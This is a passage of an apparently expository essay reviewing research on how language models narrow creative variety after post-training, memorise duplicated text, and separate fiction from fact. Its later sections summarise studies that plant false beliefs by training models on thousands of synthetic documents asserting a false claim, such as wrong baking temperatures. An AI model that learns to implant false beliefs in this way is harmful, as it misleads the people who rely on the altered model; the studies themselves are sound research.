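The direction of this result is convincing, but its size is hard to interpret. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable, so some of the measured bias may be good judgement by the raters. The units also don't match, because the measurement used the average log probability per piece of text, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the power for an answer of n pieces is only 1 + α/(nβ). With α at 0.57, β at 0.1 and 300 pieces, that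 is about 1.02, which would barely narrow the range of answers.

Typicality bias also can't explain the lighthouse by itself, because it amplifies the starting model's existing tendencies, and lighthouses are rare in pretraining text. However, developers normally begin preference training with a model already trained on example answers, which may give lighthouses a small lead over other settings. Suppose such a model sets 3% of its stories in a lighthouse and 1% in each of 97 other places. If typicality bias raised these shares to the fourth power, then after rescaling, 46% of the stories would be set in a lighthouse. A default could therefore grow from very few examples, but we can't tell from the published counts whether lighthouses had such a lead in OLMo 3.

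### Before and after post-training

Base models write more varied stories than the assistants made from them, as expected if post-training causes the narrowing, but much of the narrowing happens before preference training. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, continue poems, and scored diversity by the average difference in meaning between the results. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers, and to 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference training. Raters' typicality bias can't explain that part unless it also influenced the choice of examples.

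Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Narrative Flattening*, using four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The models continued 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a website where anyone can publish. Software labelled the main emotion of each sentence and measured how the style varied from story to story. The figures below are for *The New Yorker*.

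| | Human | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The base model's continuations were far more dramatic than the human originals and much less consistent in style. Li and colleagues think the drama comes from emotionally charged genres that are over-represented on the web. Post-training then overcorrected past the human level and made the three kinds of fiction nearly indistinguishable. The share of sentences with conflict or surprise differed by up to 17.8 percentage points among the human collections, but by only 3.3 points among the final model's continuations of them.

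A single author also repeats himself, so comparing one model with hundreds of writers may seem unfair. Li and colleagues therefore measured how much five continuations of the same opening from the same model differed from each other. Style varied only about 40% as much in the final versions as in the base model. The comparison with the base model is less clean than those among later versions, because the base model received only the story, while the later versions received it with an instruction in a chat format. In three other model families, post-training also reduced the emotional charge of the continuations and made them move between topics more evenly.

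Larger models seem to lose more variety in post-training. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Larger base models wrote stories that were more varied in setting, genre, character names and other features, but among the post-trained versions, larger models generally wrote less varied stories. In separate training runs, diversity also fell as the researchers added more example answers.

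Skobelev, Fithian and Han appeared to reach the opposite conclusion in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026). They measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, then divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. A model that sharpened the probabilities of the three endings above to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 would have a ratio of about 1.5.

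They showed mathematically that a model trained on a limited number of examples can end up with a ratio above or below 1. In one test with an artificial language, small models were too varied when trained on the smallest samples and too uniform when trained on most of the larger ones. On programming problems, two Gemma models began too uniform and two Qwen models too varied, and training on people's solutions moved all four towards the human level. On three opinion surveys, three of the four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the human level.

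The two groups' results are compatible because the groups trained their models on different examples. Springer and colleagues used assistant answers, which are much alike, while Skobelev and colleagues used answers from many different people. In both cases, more training brought the variety of the model's answers closer to that of its examples. Skobelev and colleagues didn't test stories, but their results imply that a model trained on enough stories by different authors need not write such similar ones.

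Springer and colleagues propose another remedy, in which a model learns during pretraining to write a short description of a document's subject before the document itself. Post-training then changes how the model writes the answer but not how it chooses the description. On the story test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way recovered about 85% of the variety that ordinary post-training had removed.

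### How far prompts restore variety

If post-training only hides a model's variety, the right prompt might bring it back. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five answers and the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", one model kept writing about a woman named Elara who vanishes and leaves her partner, Liam. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing at his turntables. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method made diversity 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as an ordinary prompt did. On the poem test, the preference-trained Tulu 3 recovered about two thirds of its base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, compared with 24% with an ordinary prompt.

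It isn't clear that the probabilities cause the improvement. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports people's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, of how varied the outputs in each pair were.

| | One answer at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement comes from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as requesting many answers, and sometimes worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, up to 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when the prompt asked only for answers, and 87.2% when it also asked for their probabilities. Asking for probabilities slightly helped a small Llama model. Those questions had short factual answers, so verbalized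 sampling's advantage for stories and poems may still be real.

Telling a model to be original works less well. In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' study, an instruction to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most used names, the models overused others, such as Hemlock in one Gemma model's stories, and the share of characters in English with a real first name fell from 52% to 20%. Another method nearly eliminated the repetition. The model wrote the story with blanks for the names and suggested several sets of names, and a program rejected the overused ones. This cut the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%, but the plots may have been as similar as before.

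Thennal and Hatzel tried a stronger instruction. They showed each model all the earlier stories for a prompt, including those by other models, and asked for a story as different from them as possible. The new stories were still much closer to each other than to human stories. Raising the temperature noticeably helped only the OLMo version from before preference training.

*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) provides the best evidence on how prompts affect similarity. Wilkens had GPT-5 write first chapters of novels from a basic or a detailed prompt. In the basic prompt, he named only the kind of novel. In the detailed one, he asked for originality and a plan, and included the biography of an imaginary author, which GPT-5 had modelled on a real one. The table gives the average similarity between texts of the same kind, so lower numbers mean more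 variety.

| | Human novels | GPT-5, basic prompt | GPT-5, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize-nominated fiction | 0.635 | 0.682 | 0.580 |
| Science fiction | 0.653 | 0.665 | 0.601 |
| Mystery | 0.647 | 0.657 | 0.610 |

With detailed prompts, GPT-5's chapters were more varied than the human novels. That comparison favors GPT-5 because the human figures are averages over whole books, and averaging tends to smooth out differences that a single chapter would show. The increase in variety over the basic prompt isn't affected by this averaging, and it is large for prize-nominated fiction.

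Wilkens's results seem to contradict those of Thennal and Hatzel, but the prompts differed. On Reddit, people and models responded to the same idea, and each person also drew on their own life and taste in books. Wilkens gave GPT-5 a substitute for these by using 233 biographies for the prize-style chapters. Chapters written from the same biography had an average similarity of 0.71, higher than those written with the basic prompt.

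## When one text outweighs many

Models write stories about an Elara in a lighthouse, which hardly any novelist does, but they can also repeat passages that people wrote. Training treats every copy of a text as a separate account, and a famous story also appears in quotations, summaries and retellings.

Suppose 400 people write about a restaurant visit. In 380 accounts the diner pays, and in 20 the diner leaves without paying. One of the 20 is a scene from a popular novel. The web also contains 600 exact copies of that scene, 250 copies with small changes, and 150 retellings in other people's words.

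| Texts in the corpus | Diner pays | Diner slips out | Share slipping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 380 | 1,020 | 73% |
| Without exact copies | 380 | 420 | 53% |
| Without near-copies either | 380 | 170 | 31% |
| One text per original account | 380 | 20 | 5% |

If all these texts stay in the corpus, an ideal model at temperature zero always has the diner slip out. Removing the exact copies doesn't change that. Removing the near-copies brings back the majority answer, but slipping out still has about six times its original share. Retellings of the novel's scene add no new information about restaurants, but software that compares wording treats each one as a separate text.

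### What removing duplicates changes

Developers routinely remove duplicates before training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open model, describes removing exact copies, then nearly identical documents, such as pages that differ only in their headers, and finally passages that recur within documents. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that models trained on data with duplicates produced about ten times as much memorised text as models trained on data without them.

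Removing duplicates brings training closer to one vote per writer, but Olmo 3's developers planned to repeat high-quality documents afterwards, so some texts count several times by design. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes software that finds near-copies by comparing short runs of words. The software keeps whichever document ranks higher for source and quality, which may not be the original. Its developers accept that it will sometimes remove documents that aren't duplicates. Such removals could weaken a real consensus. If 50 customers independently post "Ate, paid, left", exact matching keeps only one post. The loss is probably small, because longer accounts by different people almost never match so closely.

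Near-copies that survive are a bigger problem. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted invented passages of about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) into books and trained a small model further on those books. They tested whether they could use the model's probabilities to distinguish these passages from similar ones it had never seen. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

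| Versions of the passage in training | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, each with 4 pieces of text replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, each with 32 pieces replaced | 0.68 |

Ten slightly different versions therefore had almost the same effect as ten exact copies. Such versions are common. In The Pile, a widely used training corpus, almost 30% of the duplicated passages that Shilov and colleagues collected also had a near-copy with at most four replacements.

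In the 2026 version of this research, Shilov and de Montjoye report that a near-copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that the effect depends much more on shared wording than on shared meaning. A retelling in fresh words should then do little to help a model recite the novel, though it can still strengthen what the model learned about the events. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that during training, documents with the same meaning, such as translations, adjust more capable models in increasingly similar ways. The 150 retellings of the restaurant scene may therefore matter more in a large model than in a small one.

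### How much of a book can a model recite?

The clearest cases of one text leaving a lasting mark come from books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. None of the 14 was a chatbot. They gave a model 50 pieces of text from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

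p = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₅₀

Each q is the probability of the correct next piece, given everything before it. Because p is the product of these probabilities, it is only about 0.5% even if the model gives every correct piece a probability of 90%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per piece. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and measured its coverage, the share of the text that falls within at least one extracted continuation.

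Llama 3.1 70B reached 96.3% coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The result doesn't depend on the low threshold, because more than 75% of the book was still covered when p had to be at least 10%. The model could generate nearly the whole novel from the first few words of the first chapter, with small differences mainly in formatting and spelling.

This is an extreme case. Apart from the copyright notice, which is among the most copied passages in publishing, the researchers extracted little or nothing from most of the 200 books. Models of similar size also differed greatly on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Pythia 12B was trained on *Harry Potter* but could reproduce almost none of it.

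The seven largest models, from several companies, had all memorised the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that appear all over the internet, so a model may have learned these lines without training on the book.

If models mainly worked by copying, far more of these books should have been recoverable. The test misses passages that a model reproduces with a word or two changed, but counting those doesn't change the result much. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that, for OLMo 2 32B, allowing small differences raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

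A book with low coverage could still have had too much influence. A popular novel could shape what a model predicts will happen at a boarding school even if the model can't reproduce a sentence of it. The results for books are good evidence against copying as a general explanation, but they provide little evidence about whether the model gave each writer equal weight.

### Copies, model size and timing

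Popular books differ from obscure ones in many ways, so Cooper's results can't isolate the effect of the number of copies. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) isolated it in *Hubble* by choosing at random how often each text appeared. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into a large web corpus up to 256 times each, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

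More copies of a passage led to stronger memorisation, and the larger model needed fewer of them. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. Here real models depart from the ideal mixture because they partly forget. An ideal model would learn what follows a passage's distinctive opening however much unrelated text surrounded the passage.

The researchers also varied when the model saw the texts. The finished model had not memorised texts inserted only during the first quarter of training, but inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies evenly. Two writers with the same number of copies can therefore influence a model to different degrees, depending on when it trained on their work.

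Wei and colleagues expected models to memorise passages from popular books more easily, because other texts discuss those books. When they controlled for the number of copies, they found no noticeable difference in the 1-billion-parameter models and only a slight one in the 8-billion-parameter models. This suggests that copies and quotations explain more of Llama 3.1 70B's knowledge of *Harry Potter* than discussion of the book does, although that model is much larger than those tested and may make better use of discussion.

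Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, offer an explanation of why repetition matters. They estimated how training Pythia models on one text changes their predictions for another. When a memorised passage occurred more than five times in the corpus, training on other texts tended to undo what the model had learned, and each new copy restored some of it. Training on other texts had little effect either way on memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer, and the models retained them without repetition.

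They examined only 32 passages of each kind, and the rare ones may be more common than they look. *Position* (2026) argues that verbatim memorisation generally takes substantial repetition, and that many apparent exceptions are standard templates or frequent patterns that the model can reconstruct. A search for exact matches may also miss near-copies of a passage that occurs once.

A language model can often reproduce a passage word for word if its training data contains many copies, but usually not if it contains only one. This seems loosely equivalent to Scheherazade's rule that an event needs four sentences, although nobody chose the cut-off, and it shifts with the size of the model and the corpus. A single account can still contribute to the general pattern after its wording is lost.

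### How a general script and one scene can coexist

A model can learn how restaurant visits usually go and also memorize one novel's restaurant scene. The prompt determines which one it produces, for the same reason that a tray in the text made fast food more likely.

Suppose the scene accounts for one in a million restaurant texts, and the prompt quotes it from the beginning. The novel predicts each of its own words almost perfectly, while other restaurant texts give each one a probability of about 10%. Every quoted word then multiplies the odds in favour of the novel by ten:

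odds after n words = (1/1,000,000) × 10ⁿ

After six quoted words the odds are even, and after ten they are 10,000 to 1 in the scene's favor. If the scene appears a thousand times in the corpus, the odds are even after three words. But a user who asks how a restaurant visit goes has quoted none of the scene, so it keeps its tiny starting weight and the model describes an ordinary visit.

Real models don't store texts separately like this, and recognising a book isn't enough to recite it. By this calculation, 50 pieces of text from *Beloved* should identify the novel beyond doubt. Yet Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of it rose from about 12.5% with prompts of that length to nearly 80% with prompts of 800 pieces. The model had evidently stored much more of the book than the short prompts revealed.

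Memorisation and general ability also develop together. In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, Eichin and colleagues found that much of the memorisation happened before or around the time scores on a basic grammar test first levelled off. Hubble models that memorised inserted passages did as well on general tests as those trained without the passages, although the insertions made up at most 0.08% of the corpus.

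A model can therefore recite *Harry Potter* and still have extracted a consensus about school life. This ability is a problem for the consensus account only if the novel also changes the model's answer to an unrelated question.

### Copies against independent accounts

A thousand copies of one account may carry less weight than a thousand separate accounts when the prompt doesn't resemble the copied text. The restaurant table gave them equal weight. Wei and colleagues trained some models on biographies of invented people in many different wordings, and others on exact copies. After many repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on varied wordings was better at recalling facts when given only a person's name. In another test, they added multiple-choice questions to the training data, then presented the same questions as sentences with a blank. The more copies a model had trained on,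 the worse it did in the new format.

Varied wording didn't always help, as training a model on paraphrases of exam questions didn't help it answer the originals. Still, the biography results suggest that a model learns something more usable from a thousand different accounts than from a thousand copies, which would partly protect a consensus from one duplicated text.

When contradictory texts are equally varied, the majority usually wins. In Krestnikov's experiments with mathematical problems, when 60% of the training solutions followed a false rule, small models gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of comparisons. When 80% followed it, the figure rose to 90%. A model that weighted each rule by its share of the solutions would have favoured the more common one every time, so these models followed the majority imperfectly. The training data didn't show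 whether one person or thousands had written the false solutions.

Models can also learn to give more weight to some kinds of text than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2 7B further on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting life stories, one written like a newspaper and the other like a novel, with five texts for each. The model gave the newspaper's version the higher probability 63.9% of the time, and the preference persisted when the test sentences were written like a novel. Newspaper-style text thus seems to carry slightly more weight than novel-style text, at least on dates of birth and places of study.

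Li and colleagues suspected that the model prefers newspaper style because newspapers more often agree with other sources. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and added neutral texts that agreed with one group or the other about some of the people. When support was even, the model had almost no preference between the groups. When support was nine to one, the model preferred the better-supported group even about people for whom each group had supplied one text. Even support also removed the preference for newspaper style over novels, and nine-to-one support for the novels reversed it.

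This result resembles cultural consensus theory, which gives more weight to people who often agree with others. It goes further than counting votes on each question, because the model also applied a source's record to new questions. But the researchers made the supporting texts by putting the same facts into different templates, so nine rewordings of one claim apparently counted as much as nine independent sources. The experiment also used further training on artificial biographies, and the result may not hold for pretraining on real text.

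Preferences for real sources can be harder to trace. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted how often news outlets' names appeared in the same documents as the phrase "journalistic standards" in several possible training corpora. The counts didn't match the models' rankings of the outlets, but they are a narrow measure of reputation, and the models may not have trained on those corpora.

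None of these training experiments keeps the number of texts constant while varying the number of independent writers. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) makes a similar comparison in the prompt, where a government record conflicts with either two social media sources or one that appears twice. A pretraining version could use an invented ceremony. Researchers would add to the training data 64 accounts by different attendees who agree on the order of events, and 64 copies of one account that gives a different order. If only the number of texts matters, the model should give each order about equally often when asked a neutral question at a temperature of 1. If it gives the order from the 64 separate accounts much more often, varied accounts carry extra weight in pretraining, and one duplicated story would be less able to overturn a model's consensus.

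## Whether models keep fiction apart from fact

Pretraining processes a courtroom thriller in the same way as a court report. Because its events never happened, a novel can mislead a model even if the corpus contains only one copy.

Suppose a crime novel takes place in the invented town of Marlow Bridge and ends with a witness confessing to murder in court. A model that trained on it could go wrong in three ways:

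- It could take an invented entity for a real one and recommend a hotel in Marlow Bridge.
- It could let a fictional context change a factual answer. A user who has just asked for a courtroom story might then get a worse answer to a question about real law.
- It could take the story's events as evidence of how the world works and tell the user that witnesses often confess in court.

The mistake about witnesses matters most for consensus extraction, and a model can make it even when it correctly identifies the novel as fiction. Many readers who know that Sherlock Holmes never lived still get their idea of detective work from him.

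### How much fiction models train on

*Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) points out that OpenAI's first GPT was trained on BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels, and Google's BERT on BookCorpus and Wikipedia. It also cites Alex Reisner's 2023 study for *The Atlantic*, which found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA were fiction. Fiction's share of the whole corpus can't be calculated from that figure, because LLaMA was also trained on other kinds of text, including web pages, some of which are stories.

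To find out what novels contribute, Roland and So trained two versions of BERT on 2 billion words each. One was trained only on Wikipedia, and the other on text that was one-quarter novels. Both then filled in missing words in articles and novels that neither model had trained on.

| Training text | Missing words guessed in Wikipedia | Missing words guessed in novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 65% | 54% |
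| Wikipedia and novels | 63% | 66% |

Training on novels made the model slightly less accurate on Wikipedia and much more accurate on fiction. Even in Wikipedia articles, it was better at predicting a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "know", "want" and "could". It was worse at predicting names such as Michelle and Ronnie, perhaps only because it had trained on less of Wikipedia. Roland and So also looked at the passages from new novels where this training had helped most, taking one from each of 50 authors. Every passage had several characters, and most came from a turning point in the plot, often with one character working out what another intended.

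BERT seems to have learned about conversation and motives from fiction, since an encyclopedia hardly covers them. But BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, and newer models can also learn about conversation from internet forums. The experiment measured only word prediction, not whether BERT picked up false beliefs about the world from the novels. It does suggest that leaving fiction out of a corpus would remove useful training data.

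### Invented people and places

Models are good at recognising famous fiction. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether various things were real or fictional. They compared the probabilities it gave to the two words as the start of its answer:

p = P(real) / [P(real) + P(fictional)]

One test used 24 famous fictional entities, such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader, and 24 invented names that the model had never seen, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River. Each had a real counterpart of the same type. Separation is the average p for the real entities minus the average p for the fictional ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the model can't tell them apart. Qwen3-8B scored 0.992 with famous fiction and 0.938 with invented names.

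Sutradhar and Roger then trained 25 copies of the model further. Each copy trained on 10,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented one false claim as fact. The middle row of the table shows the average results for these copies.

| | Invented names: average p | Invented names: separation | Famous fiction: average p | Famous fiction: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
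| Original model | 0.008 | 0.938 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Trained on one false claim | 0.343 | 0.620 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Trained on many claims, each stated in a tag | 0.116 | 0.842 | 0.009 | 0.985 |

The copies still classified real things as real, but their separation fell because they accepted names absent from their training data much more often. Training on confident documents about one false claim apparently made them more likely to accept things as real in general. Famous fiction was much less affected. One likely reason is that encyclopedias and reviews explicitly describe Hogwarts as a school in a novel, while an obscure novel may have no such commentary.

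The last row shows a single model trained on documents about roughly a thousand claims, with a tag before each document stating its claim. This model kept more of its separation. The tags may have helped by signaling when to rely on the claims, but the model's training also included true claims and ordinary answers from the original model, so we can't credit the tags alone.

An obscure novel would have far less influence on a model than 10,000 documents about one claim. The question also didn't allow the answer "I don't know", and a person who had never heard of orrenite might well guess that it was a real mineral. Still, the results suggest that whether a model treats something as real depends partly on how trustworthy the rest of its training text is.

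### When fiction comes before the question

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested whether fiction in the prompt changes a model's answers about the real world. They put 100 statements before each question. Some lists contained statements from familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others used made-up names, such as a city called Norminsk in a place called Jamoates. The model then had to say whether a true statement, such as that Surat is in India, was true, false or neither.

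The table gives the share of true statements that a model accepted without a list but not with one. Each figure is the median for 21 open models.

| Statements before the question | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up names, spelled like real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Made-up names, spelled like fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Familiar fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Familiar fiction, only what is true in the story | 17% | 29% |

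Familiar fiction did less damage, perhaps because a model that knows Bikini Bottom from a cartoon can keep it apart from real geography, whereas it knows of no fiction that includes Norminsk. But even familiar fiction made the median model lose about a quarter of its correct answers about cities. A bare list of 100 statements is also unlike a story. The statements aren't labeled as fictional, so a model may treat them as a hint about the answers the user wants.

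Dies and colleagues also report that the models' internal representations were much more stable, with fewer than 8% of the true statements changing classification. For that test, they relabelled the invented statements as true and retrained a classifier on the model's internal state, instead of putting the lists in the prompt. The low figure means that the model represents true statements differently from invented ones, but the test didn't measure how a fictional context affects those representations.

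In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell from the internal state of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, whether a yes-or-no answer was factual. They then applied it after different conversations. In one, the user asks for a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and the assistant provides it. The classifier's readings for questions related to the story hardly changed. They changed somewhat more when the story was about a conscious language model also called Gemma.

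Role-play had a much larger effect. In one conversation the assistant discusses its own consciousness, and in another it preaches about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The readings for questions on those topics reversed, so false answers registered as factual. The model's accuracy also fell.

| Questions | No conversation | After the role-play |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% |
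| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The chakra questions are easier to interpret than the questions about consciousness, because scoring the latter means deciding whether a language model has experiences. The effect occurred even when the researchers replayed a conversation written by a model other than Gemma. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model, the readings switched back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think that Gemma was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed.

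Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found a much smaller change in Llama 3.3 70B. They had it play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, who would have believed that an invisible aether carries light waves. They scored statements using the model's internal state, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Training the model further on 300 in-character answers raised the score of such outdated beliefs by only 0.05. When the researchers wrote one of these claims as the model's own answer and then challenged it, the model defended the claim 14% of the time. More intensive character training raised the score by 0.12 and the defence rate to 62%.

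The two groups tested different models and topics, which may explain the different results. Another difference is that Sturgeon and colleagues mainly told or taught the model who it was, while in Lampinen's conversations the assistant had already argued for the kind of claim it was then asked about. A model may be able to speak as Darwin without losing track of modern physics, yet become unreliable about a claim it has just defended for several turns.

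An explicit request for a story seems fairly safe by comparison, but the evidence comes from only two stories. These experiments also cover only fiction in the prompt, so a model that answers correctly after any number of stories could still have learned something false from novels during pretraining.

### Recognising impossible events

A model could avoid some false lessons by detecting that a story's events could not happen. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for this ability in models' internal states, using sentences about events that were probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with yesterday).

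For each two kinds, they took many pairs of sentences that differed in little else and calculated the average difference between the model's internal states:

v = average of [h(probable sentence) − h(impossible sentence)]

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the sentence in one layer of the model, read at the final full stop. The result, v, is a direction in the model's internal space. To classify a new pair of sentences, the researchers multiplied each sentence's numbers by the corresponding numbers in v and added up the products. They took the sentence with the higher total to be the more probable one.

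They calculated the directions from one collection of sentences and tested them on three others, which included different kinds of impossibility, such as a baby about to be born with two wings. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions separated the kinds of event at least as accurately as sentence probability did, and sometimes far more so. Results for smaller models were mixed.

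Sentence probability fails partly because related words raise it. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" can be more probable than a version in which a traveller provides the funding, because its words often occur together. This problem did not affect the directions. Kauf and colleagues used sentence probability to measure the gap between models and people, so their result may understate what models have learned.

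The directions also matched people's judgements more closely than sentence probability did. Lepori and colleagues used each to predict how many people would call an event possible. These are some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B.

| Someone is about to... | People who call it possible | Prediction from the directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
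| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Models seem to use this information as well as hold it. When Lepori and colleagues added a multiple of the "impossible" direction to Gemma 2 2B's internal state, its completions of "Someone fed the child with a" changed from things like a spoon to things like a video game. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the method worked better for some sentences than others.

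These directions measure how plausible an event is, not whether the text is fiction. A model could use them to disregard a dragon, but most events in a realistic novel are possible, and newspapers report improbable events that really happened. The distinction between improbable and impossible events was also the last to appear as models got larger and trained for longer. A witness confessing in court is only improbable, so plausibility alone would not give a model reason to ignore the crime novel.

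### Learning which sources to trust

A model might instead learn that novels are poor evidence about courts. A law textbook helps it predict court reports more than a thriller does, because the textbook and the reports describe the same institutions. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether such a difference in usefulness changes how much a model learns from new text.

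Researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model, on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two random strings. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" begins with the string "qwerty" and means that xyz is Cleopatra. Definitions with the reliable string always agreed with the answers, so the answers about xyz would describe a queen. The other string marked definitions that never agreed with the answers, such as one that defined abc as Socrates when the answers said that abc had lived in the UK.

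The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable string. Nothing in the new text indicated which definitions were reliable, so the model must have learned earlier to learn more from definitions with that string.

One possible explanation is that training on a definition changes the model in much the same direction as training on the matching answers would, so the model can answer questions it has never seen. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, for new aliases, this similarity was greater for definitions with the reliable string. They could not establish what causes the similarity.

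The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. It disappeared when a string agreed with the answers only half the time. When the strings indicated reliability correctly 95% of the time, the model followed them even in the other 5% of cases, where the answers contradicted them. A model that treated real sources this way would absorb a trusted newspaper's mistakes and ignore accurate information about the courts in a carefully researched novel.

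The effect was small, and the text was very unlike a real corpus. One direct test asked the model to name the person behind an alias, and definitions with an unfamiliar third string worked better than those with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this. The model may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable string, as it would also need to do with fiction. The slight preference for newspaper style over novel style that Li, Cao and colleagues found in Llama 2 would fit this explanation.

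A later experiment gives some reason for doubt. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents for each of 24 false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. The model usually applied the claims in related tasks, such as writing a recipe or code for a smart oven, but did so less reliably when they contradicted basic knowledge. It accepted the claims to the same extent whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, fictional ones, or none at all. Acceptance depended much more on whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another.

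These results don't contradict the experiment with aliases, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model a record of which source had been wrong, while all of Slocum's documents supported the same claim, whatever names they cited. Prestigious names evidently had little effect on Slocum's model, but changing the names didn't change the genre of the documents. The model might still have discounted the claims if they had appeared in a thriller.

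### Realistic fiction without a label

A chapter of a novel may appear in a web corpus without its cover, its author's name or any statement that it is fiction, so the model has to recognise from the writing that it is fiction. Suppose a corpus contains 600 fictional murder trials and 400 real ones, and a witness confesses in 20% of the fictional trials and 1% of the real ones. The table shows how often a witness confesses in the remaining accounts after the model disregards some of the fiction.

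| Fictional trials disregarded | Trials with a confession |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Half | 9.1% |
| 90% | 3.5% |
| 99% | 1.3% |
| All | 1.0% |

A model that recognises nine out of ten stories would still overestimate the frequency of confessions by a factor of 3.5 if it missed the rest at random. It would probably miss the most realistic stories more often, and the mistakes in those are harder to notice.

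Extracting a consensus from accounts of trials would remove the confession, because most trials do not have one, but would keep a convention that most fictional trials share and real reports rarely mention. For example, judges in England and Wales do not use gavels, but fictional ones often do, and a court reporter has no reason to note their absence. Many web pages correct this well-known mistake, so a model may well get it right. Less famous conventions of courtroom, hospital and police dramas may have no such corrections.

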